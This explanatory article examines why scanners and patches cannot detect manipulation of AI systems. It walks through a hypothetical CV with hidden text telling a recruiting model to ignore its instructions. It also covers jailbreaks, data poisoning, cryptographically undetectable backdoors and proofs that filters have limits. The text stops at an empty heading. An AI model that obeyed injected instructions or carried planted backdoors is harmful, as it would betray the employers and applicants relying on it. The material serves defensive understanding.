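# Why vulnerability scanners and patching fail to detect manipulation of AI systems

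## What scanners check, what patches change, and how an AI system is manipulated

A vulnerability scanner compares software with a list of known defects. Depending on its type, it checks the software's name and version, configuration, source code or responses to test messages. When the scanner reports a match, the usual remedy is a patch, a change that removes the defective code. Organisations repeat a cycle of scanning, patching, and scanning again to confirm that the defect is gone.

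AI systems run on ordinary software, so scanning and patching apply to them too. They can also be manipulated, which means someone uses their inputs or training data to make them behave against their owner's intention, without exploiting a coding error. For example, a job applicant might hide a sentence in a CV so that a screening model recommends an interview. The applicant has not broken into any system, and every program involved may be fully patched.

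Security specialists would still call the weakness behind such a trick a vulnerability. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses the definition of the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of security flaws. The center defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Vulnerabilities can come from coding defects, design decisions or unexpected interactions between systems. Scanners and patches deal with far fewer problems than this definition covers.

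### How a version-based scanner works

Infrastructure scanners, which check servers and network equipment, rely largely on version numbers. *Vulnerability scanning tools and services*, 2021 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the steps. The scanner searches a range of network addresses for machines that respond and the services they offer. It then probes each service to identify the product, often from the banner, a line of text containing the server software's name and version. It looks up that product and version in a library of products with known vulnerabilities and reports any match.

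Spring and colleagues give the example of a scanner that finds a server running version 2.2.31 of Apache HTTP Server, a program that delivers web pages. Looking up that version returns CVE-2017-9788. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability in a product its own identifier. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds affected versions to the catalogue's records, along with a severity score from 0 to 10 on a standard scale, the CVSS. NVD's *CVE-2017-9788 Detail* lists every Apache release before 2.2.34 as affected, as well as the 2.4 releases before 2.4.27. Version 2.2.31 is earlier than 2.2.34, so the scanner reports the server as vulnerable.

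The flaw is that Apache failed to clear a piece of memory between one part of a login header and the next, so a malformed header could bring back data left over from an earlier request. Some scanners send harmless test messages to check for a flaw directly, but a version lookup requires neither these tests nor any information about how the flaw works, because people have already found the mistake, described it and recorded which versions contain it. The NVD record also assigns the flaw to two types from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the general ways software goes wrong. A version-based scanner cannot use a type alone, because it needs a specific entry that lists a product and a range of versions.

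A program's version number doesn't always show which security fixes it contains. Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux for businesses, often copies a security fix into an older release of a program without moving to the newer release that first contained it. Scanners that rely on the original version number then report a flaw that has already been fixed. Juniper's *False Positives Management* describes a scanner that reads "2.2.15" in an Apache banner, while the machine has package 2.2.15-39, which includes the fix. Giving the scanner login credentials helps because it can then read the full package details from inside the machine.

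The opposite error occurs when a record is missing or lacks detail. The US standards agency NIST, which runs the NVD, added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not keep up. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) reports that NIST now adds these details only to priority entries, such as flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software that the federal government uses. Other entries stay in the database, labeled "Not Scheduled". A scanner that relies on the NVD for version ranges has less information about them. The gap also matters legally because, as Spring and colleagues point out, when US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD".

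### Scanners for code, libraries and web applications

Other scanners can check parts of a system that a version lookup cannot. Code scanners search a program's source or compiled code for patterns known to be mistakes. According to OWASP's *Source Code Analysis Tools*, a guide from a non-profit organisation for software security, they are good at finding buffer overflows (where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it) and SQL injection (where a database runs text from a web form as a command). They report the file and line number of each match. Dependency scanners check the libraries, or ready-made components, that a program uses. OWASP's *Project Summary* for one such tool, Dependency-Check, describes how it extracts identifying details from each library, matches them loosely against a standard list of product names, and adds the corresponding CVE entries to its report.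 Web application scanners interact with a running site much as a browser would, sending requests that should produce a recognisable reply if a certain type of flaw is present. They can therefore find mistakes in custom-built software that no catalogue lists.

Each type of scanner depends on prior knowledge. A code scanner needs the pattern of the mistake, and a dependency scanner needs a published entry for the library. A web scanner needs a test request and a known reply that reveals the flaw, such as a database error where the site should have returned a page. The web scanner comes closest to testing behaviour, and it works because the revealing reply is the same whatever the website is for.

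### What a patch changes

NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) describes patching as applying a change to installed software that corrects a problem or adds a capability. The important case for security is a patch that removes the vulnerable code, which Spring and colleagues call a fix. They distinguish a fix from a mitigation, which leaves the code in place but makes the vulnerability harder to exploit or less harmful. Dividing a network into separate zones and filtering incoming traffic are both mitigations.

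The advisory for the Apache flaw includes one of each. In *CVE-2017-9788*, written for the Apache Software Foundation, Rowe (2017) told users to upgrade to version 2.4.27, or at least to 2.2.34, or else to configure the server to reject any request whose login header lacked an equals sign in a certain place. The upgrade makes the malformed header harmless, while the filter leaves the defective code running, so the server is safe only if the filter catches every bad header before it reaches that code. This is feasible here because all the bad headers share a form that a single, though complicated, rule can describe. The narrower sense of "mitigation", which excludes patching, is worth keeping because it distinguishes blocking bad input from fixing the code. It is not universal, however. Rowe lists both options under the heading "Mitigation", and the NIST guide also uses the word broadly enough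 to include patching.

Souppaya and Scarfone observe that a patch, update or upgrade is the only response that can completely eliminate a vulnerability without removing functionality. An owner can always switch off the vulnerable feature, but a patch is possible only if somebody has located the defective code and replacement code exists that does the intended job without the defect. The owner also needs a way to confirm that the change took effect. For Apache this is easy, because the new version number falls outside the affected range and the next scan comes back clean.

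### The layers of an AI application

An example from the NCSC helps show where these tools apply. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, describes a hypothetical recruiting system built on a large language model. Such a model continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The recruiter instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements of the job, and the system then adds each candidate's CV.

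Such a system has several layers. The operating system is at the bottom, followed by the web server, libraries (including one that extracts text from PDF files), and the developers' own application code. The model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers set during training. On each run, the application assembles a prompt, the text the model receives, from the owner's instructions and outside content such as the CV. The model may also have tools that let it act, for example by sending an email or updating the applicant database. An AI system with such tools is often called an agent.

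| Layer | In the recruiting system | What the scanners inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and server | Host machine, web server | Infrastructure scanner: versions, missing patches, settings |
| Libraries | PDF reader, machine-learning library | Dependency scanner: versions with CVE entries |
| Application code | Upload page, code that assembles the prompt | Code scanner: known patterns. Web scanner: telltale replies |
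| Model weights | File of numbers from the model's supplier | At most the file's version, or program code hidden in the file; not how the model will respond |
| Prompt | The instruction to score the CV | Nothing; to a code scanner it is a piece of text |
| Outside content | The candidate's CV | Nothing; it arrives after the scan |
| Tools | Email, applicant database | The tools' own software and access settings; not whether a particular use is wanted |

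Coverage is good in the upper half of the table but drops quickly in the lower half. In principle, a version-based scanner could check a model like any other product if a catalogue listed "version 3 of this model" as defective. However, few flaws of this kind have identifiers, so the scanner has little to look up.

### Five kinds of manipulation

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. In the direct form, the user types the text. In the indirect form, the text arrives in content the system reads, such as an email or a CV, so the attacker needs no access to the system.

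A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is usually the user, and the attack overcomes the model's training. Indirect prompt injection instead serves an outsider, who may want only output that the model is allowed to produce. For example, a recruiting system is allowed to recommend someone for an interview, as long as it recommends the right people.

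An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Spring and colleagues mention stickers on stop signs, which became a security problem only when cars began to drive themselves. Much of the research assumes that the attacker can make only small changes. Spring and colleagues find this implausible because someone who can alter a file can usually alter as much of it as they like.

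In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in the training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The attack is over by the time the owner installs the model, and its effects are spread through the weights.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, trained into a model, that appears only in response to a trigger such as a particular phrase. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data, or by tampering with a model and releasing it for others to download. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so an owner who tests it on everyday inputs will see nothing wrong.

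### A CV with hidden text

In David C's example, a candidate adds text to the CV, hidden from human readers, telling the model to ignore the recruiter's instruction and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated text that should have been data as an instruction. Suppose the company has applied every available patch and runs all four types of scanner on the system.

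The infrastructure scanner finds no weak passwords or exposed services, and it finds that the operating system and web server are current versions not listed as affected by any known vulnerability. The dependency scanner finds no CVE entries for the installed versions of the PDF reader and other libraries. Both results are correct, and scanning again after the CV arrived would give the same results, because the CV doesn't change any software.

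The code scanner reads the line where the trouble occurs, which joins the recruiter's instruction and the text of the CV into a single prompt. If that line built a database command in the same way, a good code scanner would flag it as SQL injection, and the developer would replace it with a parameterised query, which passes the outside text separately so that the database can never interpret it as a command. A scanner could also have a rule that flags the joining of outside text to a prompt, and OWASP's list of code scanners already includes one made for AI agents. But the rule would flag every system that reads documents with a language model, including those that work as intended. The developer would also have no equivalent of a parameterised query to use instead, because a language model does not strictly separate data from instructions. The warning would be useful as a note about the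 design, but it would not locate a mistake in the code.

The web scanner submits database commands and scripts through the upload page. The application stores them as plain text and returns a normal page, so this check passes too. Somebody could write a test that submits a CV with hidden text, but the scanner would then have to decide whether the resulting approval was wrong, which depends on the candidate and the job. There is no equivalent of a database error to show that the manipulation worked. A tool that attempts such judgements is doing a behavioural test, which sends inputs to a running AI system and assesses the responses, and it needs its own supporting evidence.

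The request is also well formed. A filter could pick out the Apache attack because it required a header that broke the format. The CV is a valid PDF, submitted through the applications page by a person entitled to apply. Its hidden text consists of ordinary sentences, and the PDF format permits text that does not show on the page. The AI system then returns a score or recommendation of the type the software expects.

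The developer has no faulty line of code to replace. The PDF reader correctly returned the text in the file, and the application passed that text to the model, which is the purpose of the product. The model has no line of code that makes it obey the CV, only weights, and those same weights enable it to follow the recruiter's instruction. The company could stop sending CVs to the model, which would work, but in the NIST guide's terms this is removing functionality, not patching.

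Discarding any text that a human reader would not see would defeat this particular CV, but it would not remove the vulnerability. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on defending such systems, attributes the weakness to untrusted candidate text reaching the channel that carries instructions, and treats each method of concealment as just a means of delivery. A sentence in plain view could have the same effect on the model if no human read the document closely. Filtering by wording is weaker still. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase without limit. A filter for CVs would have to handle anything that can be said in a human language, unlike the filter for Apache, which had one malformed pattern to catch.

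Some job applicants hide text in their résumés, but few of them hide commands. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), by Mohan Zhang of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and colleagues, examined résumés from a commercial recruiting service. One of the study's detectors applies visual rules to find text that a reader may not see, then uses a language model to classify each excerpt as benign or malicious. According to a Japanese summary of the study, ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIをだます「就活ハック」の手口* (2026), 2,030 of 196,682 résumés, about 1%, contained hidden text meant to sway the selection. More than nine in ten of those contained only extra skills, experience or keywords. That leaves roughly 140 résumés with a direct instruction, or 7 in every 10,000. Hidden keywords can also mislead older software that counts matching terms, and applicants were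 hiding them before generative AI became widespread. The share of résumés with hidden text rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and was back down to 0.67% in late 2025.

The study did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone get hired. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on a related question: how self-promotional text that adds no qualifications affects the way language models rank candidates. The text reliably improved a candidate's rank when candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it. As more candidates used it, the advantage shrank and then collapsed. When candidates differed in quality, the text worked less well on average, though it occasionally lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one. The manipulation therefore worked in the settings they tested, but its effect was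 limited. It also requires very little of the applicant, who Zhang and colleagues assume can edit a PDF but cannot observe or query the system that will read it.

### What scanning still catches

Scanning is still useful for AI systems. If the recruiting system ran on Apache 2.2.31, an outsider might obtain fragments of other people's requests from the server's memory, however well the model behaved. Machine-learning software also has ordinary bugs. Spring and colleagues cite CVE-2018-10055, a memory error in the widely used TensorFlow library, as a flaw that existing procedures handle without difficulty. Scanning can even reduce the harm from manipulation. *Vulnerability Scanning*, published by MITRE, which leads the CVE programme, includes overly permissive access rights among the things that cloud-service scanners look for. A model that has been manipulated into misusing the applicant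 database can do less damage if its account can read only one job's applications.

Scanners also miss flaws in conventional software. OWASP says that code scanners automatically identify only a relatively small percentage of security flaws and struggle with authentication and access control problems. Konstantinov (2025), in slides for the Black Hat Europe security conference, reported that tools detected 80% to 100% of vulnerabilities in a standard benchmark but none in a more realistic set, finding easy bugs but missing logic errors. NCSC says that automated scanning cannot match the breadth and depth of manual testing.

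Scanners also miss flaws in conventional software. Imagine that the recruiting site lets any logged-in applicant open another applicant's file by changing a number in the web address. That request is also well formed, no CVE entry exists for a company's private website, and a scanner may well miss the flaw. Once somebody notices it, though, the developer can add a check that the file belongs to the person requesting it, and the site will then refuse every such request, however the attacker words it. Nobody has a comparable check to add inside the model for the hidden text in the CV. David C doubts that anyone ever will, and advises accepting that the model can be confused and using ordinary code outside it to limit what a confused model can do.

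Some specialists put more emphasis on the similarities between AI vulnerabilities and traditional ones. In July 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center brought together security practitioners, machine-learning researchers, lawyers and officials to compare the two. Most participants acknowledged differences but still recommended that organisations actively experiment with extending their existing security processes to cover AI.

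## Theoretical arguments that behaviour cannot be checked like code

The CV with hidden text passed every scan because it contained nothing the scanners were built to detect. Several arguments suggest that a scanner for behaviour, which might eventually close this gap, would be much harder to build than one for code. They concern how language models process text, the difficulty of defining a failure, and the number of inputs that would need testing. Some are mathematical proofs, but their assumptions limit how far they apply to real systems.

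### Instructions and data

David C starts from the difference between a database and a language model. A database engine executes instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. Because the engine processes instructions and data differently, engineers can enforce the distinction with a parameterised query. This guarantees the separation for every possible string, including attacks nobody has thought of, so engineers don't have to test strings one by one.

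A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from the whole prompt. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give the recruiter's instruction priority, or search the CV for suspicious text. David C describes these measures as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not have one. They can make an attack less likely to work, but none offers the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

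David C recommends thinking of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem rather than a variant of SQL injection. A confused deputy is a program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The recruiting site that let applicants open each other's files is a simple case, and the developer could fix it by making the site check who made each request.

Suppose the recruiting model can read the applicant database and send email, but a candidate can do neither. If text in a CV leads the model to email out other candidates' details, the model has used the recruiter's authority on the candidate's behalf. The usual fix would require the model to track who wrote each part of the prompt and act on each part only with that person's authority. It cannot do this reliably, because the recruiter's and candidate's words both feed into the same prediction. This is why David C calls language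 models "inherently confusable". The article advises developers to assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools allow, and suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Do models follow role labels?

Developers do give models something like a boundary. Chat software wraps each part of the prompt in special markers that identify it as, for example, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message or the output of a tool. Developers train models to give the system prompt the most authority and tool output the least. The software adds the markers, so an outsider normally cannot insert real ones.

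Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models use these labels to recognise where text came from. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probe to real conversations in four models and found that the style of the text outweighed its label. When they relabelled users' messages as tool output, the probe still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

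This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. The command was the same throughout, which makes it less likely that persuasive wording explains the difference. However, the four models had only 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

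Labels can still be useful. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on direct conflicts between the system prompt and the user. The system label gave instructions more authority in some models and had little effect in others, and some models followed an instruction less often when it carried the label. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. Yet the researchers found an internal signal related to how the model resolved the conflict, and strengthening it raised compliance from 13% to 53%. A model can therefore contain useful information about a conflict without acting on it. Better training might help models use that information, though *The Illusion of Role Separation* raises the concern that such training may only teach them to recognise familiar attacks.

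Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that no amount of training can provide a guarantee. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the word "approve" starts as the same list whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it. Suppose somebody must guess from the model's internal numbers whether a piece of text is trusted, and that each answer is equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

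error = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the trusted and untrusted numbers are. It is 0 if they follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.99, even the best possible guesser is wrong 0.5% of the time.

The overlap is certain for tokens on their own. Pant and colleagues assume it also exists deeper in the model, where each token's numbers reflect its context as well. This assumption is plausible, but it is a large part of what a defender would dispute. Their theorem also rules out only perfect protection. It does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, block the flow of information between them, or leave decisions about tools to a program outside the model. They compare the problem to buffer overflows, which are possible because computers keep programs and data in the same memory. Engineers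 needed about three decades of hardware changes, runtime protections and safer programming languages to bring buffer overflows under control.

Researchers are trying to add a similar separation to language models. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training models on prompts divided into labelled blocks of instructions and data. The model should carry out an instruction only when an explicit call names it. The labels give the model a clearer signal, but it still has to learn to follow them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that learning alone cannot guarantee the separation, because if a model infers the boundary from the text, an attacker who writes some of that text can imitate whatever the model relies on. The paper limits this claim to systems that keep no unforgeable record, outside the model, of where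 text came from.

### The specification problem

Even a perfect boundary would not settle what the system should do. A request in an email is just information if a recruiter asks an assistant to summarise the email, but it may be something to act on if the recruiter asks the assistant to deal with the email. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) makes this point with an agent that must not share project details outside its organisation. The same email carries no instruction in one version of the scenario but amounts to a directive to share the details in the other, so a scanner that read only the email could not tell the two versions apart.

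To find a failure, any scanner needs a written condition that defines one. Researchers who verify neural networks mathematically state this condition explicitly. As *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) sets out, they ask whether

for every input x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)),

where f is the network, P describes the inputs of interest, and Q describes an acceptable output. A verifier can try to prove this statement or find a counterexample, but someone must first write P and Q.

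Almost any ordinary program should be free of flaws such as buffer overflows and SQL injection, whatever its purpose. Code scanners can therefore look for these flaws without a full account of what each program is meant to do. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that correctness is often natural to define for programs, with eventually finishing as one condition, but that its meaning for a neural network can be unclear. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) reports that researchers have concentrated on a narrow set of properties, especially local robustness, which requires that small changes to an input not change the output.

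The recruiting system shows how hard it is to write an adequate condition. The developer could require that adding hidden text to a CV never changes its score. This is precise enough to test and would catch the CV from the previous section, but it would not cover a visible sentence addressed to the model. The developer might instead require that the score depend only on the candidate's qualifications. Someone must then define a qualification and decide whether a confident description of ordinary work counts as evidence or manipulation. Recruiters disagree about this, and few companies have written down an answer.

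Conventional software has this problem too. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) observes that formal verification is only as good as the specification it checks against, and that missing specifications significantly hinder its use in production code. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) still identifies the effort of writing them as a fundamental constraint. But a programmer without a full specification can still check for memory errors, while the owner of a language model has few such generic rules to check. The clearest ones restrict actions, such as never emailing an address outside the company, and ordinary code can enforce those without examining the model.

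### The number of possible inputs

Suppose somebody did write a complete condition for failure. They could then try to check the model on every input. A typical vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so the number of possible inputs exactly 20 tokens long is

100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰.

A computer that tested a billion of these every second would need more than 10⁸³ years. Most of the inputs would be gibberish, but a CV runs to hundreds of tokens, so there are still far more meaningful CVs than anyone could test.

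A language model with limits on input and output length can receive only finitely many inputs, and it finishes a bounded calculation on each. In principle, one could run them all and list the failures, but this would take too long. People sometimes attribute the difficulty to undecidability instead. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, apply this theorem to filters that must judge what a program in a prompt or response would do. They acknowledge that it does not technically apply in practice, because real inputs, outputs and computer memories are finite.

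Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to test, even a web form that accepts only 20 words. But a programmer can make an argument about the code that covers every input at once, as with the parameterised query. Researchers have built tools that construct such arguments for neural networks, but they are hard to apply to large language models, which have billions of parameters, and the property in question is usually much harder to state than local robustness. Without such an argument, the owner has to test a sample of inputs.

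### What a clean test shows

Imagine that a company tests its recruiting system on 1,000 randomly chosen manipulated CVs and the system handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with it, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.003.

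The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That sounds reassuring until one considers an attacker who can try repeatedly. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The 95% appears twice because the same equation gives both the test's confidence level and the attacker's chance of success. A clean test cannot rule out a failure rate at which an equally long series of attacks would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be much lower. At 0.01%, 1,000 attempts would have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. But the test cannot distinguish these cases, and lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

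The calculation also assumes that the attacker draws from the same pool of inputs as the tester, which favours the defender. Attackers look for inputs that work, and they can learn from their failures. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, six models complied with at most 4% of harmful requests, even when the requests came with standard jailbreaks. Against a new attack that the researchers designed to exploit role confusion, the failure rate ranged from 17% to more than 80%, and averaged 60%. The earlier scores were accurate for the attacks tested, but were of little use in predicting how the models would respond to a new one.

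An attacker who helped make the model has a further advantage. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a system for approving loans. The bank can measure the system's accuracy on a random sample of applications, but the company can plant behaviour that appears only on inputs so rare that the bank will never come across them by chance.

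### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in some settings the bank could not find the backdoor with cleverer tests either. Their proofs rely on cryptographic problems that researchers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

The first construction works with any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. An input with a valid signature triggers the backdoor. If secure signatures exist, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier behaves differently from the original, so behavioural testing cannot detect the backdoor. An inspector who reads the weights might notice the signature check, because this construction does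 not hide it.

The second construction hides the backdoor from an inspector who has both the weights and the training data. The trainer departs from the agreed procedure only by tampering with its random numbers. Telling the altered model from an honestly trained one would require solving a problem that the researchers assume is intractable. However, the proof covers only small networks with a single hidden layer, in which part of the network stays random. Large language models are much deeper, and developers train all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

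The two proofs rule out a general scanner that could certify any model from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors. Neither shows that any existing model has a backdoor, or that inspectors could not find a less carefully hidden one. Both concern a malicious trainer, so they do not apply to the candidate with a doctored CV.

The later paper *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the second kind of result to any training method, and to language models, if the developer obfuscates the model after training. Obfuscation here is a strong cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works without changing what it does. The proof does not apply to ordinary weights, because it compares the backdoored model with models without a backdoor that have also been obfuscated.

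*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reaches a more encouraging conclusion for defenders against data poisoning. Suppose an attacker can influence the model only through the labels on training examples, which show whether each example should trigger the backdoor. For the attack to work, the model must learn from those examples how to recognise triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn the same rule by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models fitted this pattern.

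However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an owner who doesn't suspect a backdoor has none. Kaneko states that reconstructing the rule is different from detecting a backdoor. Kaneko's result therefore does not contradict those of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attackers alter the model or its random numbers directly. It would help most after an incident, once investigators had collected some triggers.

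### Behaviours that training leaves behind

A model may also have unwanted behaviours that nobody planted. Developers use further training to make these rare, but *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, rarity does not make them harmless.

They represent the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

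P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₊ is well behaved and P₋ is badly behaved. The number α is the weight of the bad part before the model has read a prompt, and training can make it very small. The prompt then acts as evidence about which source is speaking. If a prompt consists of sentences typical of P₋, each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by roughly e^β, where β measures how easy it is to tell the two sources apart. The bad part takes over after about log(1/α)/β sentences. To bring the model's behaviour within ε of the bad part's worst guaranteed level, the theorem gives a sufficient length of

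(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β.

The required prompt length grows only logarithmically as the bad part of the model becomes rarer. If log(1/α) = 30 and β = 10, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimate for Llama models, the bad part starts with a weight of about one in ten trillion. With ε = 0.1, a prompt of four sentences is enough to elicit the bad behaviour. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer would lengthen the required prompt by less than one sentence.

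When the researchers tried their method on a version of Llama 2 that its developer had trained to behave well, the model's behaviour deteriorated after a few sentences, roughly as predicted. They could not extract the model's real "bad part", so they used a separately trained model in its place.

The proof depends mostly on the assumption that a model behaves like this mixture, with one part that stays bad whatever it reads. A model that ignores its prompt and produces a bad sentence one time in a million has an unwanted behaviour with a probability above zero, but no prompt can make that behaviour more likely. Real models respond to prompts, but they may disregard some sentences or change character partway through a text, and the theorem does not cover these cases. It also does not apply if training removes the bad part entirely. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could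 in theory protect a model, since the required prompt gets longer as α shrinks.

They also prove that, among common defences, choosing the best of n responses adds only log(n)/β to the required length, and putting protective text at the start of the prompt adds an amount roughly proportional to the length of that text. A later paper, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), examines how much any training method could improve a given model according to a given measure of good behaviour. Knowing this limit would show how close current methods are to the best possible, but not whether a hostile prompt could undo their effects.

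### Filters that judge meaning

If the model offers no guarantee, the owner could put a filter around it. After discussing Rice's theorem, Glukhov and colleagues described a limit on such filters that applies to outputs of limited length. Suppose a user asks a model to encode its answer with a method that only the user can reverse. If the original answer was forbidden, the encoded version should be forbidden too, because the user can recover the same content. But a suitable code could turn any forbidden text into any permitted text. A filter that checks only the output, without information about which codes the user can reverse, would therefore have to allow everything or block everything.

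The theorem assumes that the model can carry out any encoding the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues concede that models may fail at this, since they make mistakes even in arithmetic, but point out that a model with a code interpreter could do it. More importantly, the theorem shows that an output could hide forbidden content but does not establish how likely this is. An ordinary thank-you note could in principle be an encoded recipe for a weapon, but a filter that lets such notes through will rarely be wrong. The argument also fits jailbreaks better than indirect prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the person who receives the output wants the forbidden content and can decode it. When a planted instruction makes an agent email a file to a stranger, the harm comes from the action, which a program can often observe directly.

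*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion through a different argument, about filters that check prompts and run significantly faster than the model they protect. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long calculation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request behind such a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. If such puzzles exist, there are models for which no fast filter can distinguish the harmful prompts from innocent ones.

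The main theorem proves only that there are models with this weakness. The model in the proof contains a procedure for finding the puzzle, solving it and obeying the result, which Ball and colleagues acknowledge may be contrived. They defend the result by pointing to the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), which exploited a flaw that people had regarded as theoretical. That is a fair warning, but it does not show that models in use today behave this way. The theorem also does not rule out an effective filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that an owner with such a filter would have little reason to use the untrusted model, and would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. If the model and the attacker share a secret, they can defeat stronger filters too, but this requires a model that cooperates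 with the attacker.

Their theorem about outputs applies even to filters that run for longer than the model. However, in the proof they construct the definition of harm together with the model, so that text indistinguishable from a safe answer counts as harmful. The theorem therefore shows that output filtering cannot work for every model and every kind of harm, but it does not rule out a filter that recognises, say, instructions for making a bomb. The paper's broader conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, holds only if it means that they cannot guarantee safety in every case.

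*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) examines defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. It proves that no such defence can do all of the following: give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and always produce a safe result. The proof treats prompts as points in one connected space, with a danger score that changes smoothly from point to point. A series of safe prompts can approach the boundary, where the score reaches the limit for safety. The defence leaves each of these prompts unchanged, and because it gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt at the boundary unchanged, even though that prompt is not strictly safe.

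Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so the doubt concerns how well the assumptions fit real systems. The basic theorem guarantees only that a prompt exactly at the safety limit gets through. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, they must assume that the danger score rises steeply enough near that limit. Text consists of separate tokens rather than points on a smooth surface, so they also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a complete defence must sometimes give two different prompts the same rewrite. This matters little if the defence replaces every attack with the same harmless sentence. The theorems also do not rule out filters that reject prompts instead of rewriting them, checks on the model's output, human review, or changes to the model itself.

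## A thought experiment: handling model flaws as ordinary vulnerabilities

Organisations have no guarantee that a model will behave as intended, so they need a procedure for when somebody shows that it doesn't. For ordinary software, that procedure usually starts with a CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if machine learning flaws received these identifiers too, and followed the consequences through each stage of the existing process. They worked at the institute that houses the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which can assign CVE identifiers, so they could apply the actual rules to a flaw that CERT/CC had already described.

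The researchers built the thought experiment around the CVE identifier because scanners look for CVEs and security teams plan their work by them. They also hoped a shared label would get machine-learning researchers and security staff talking, since the two groups had little common vocabulary.

### The test case

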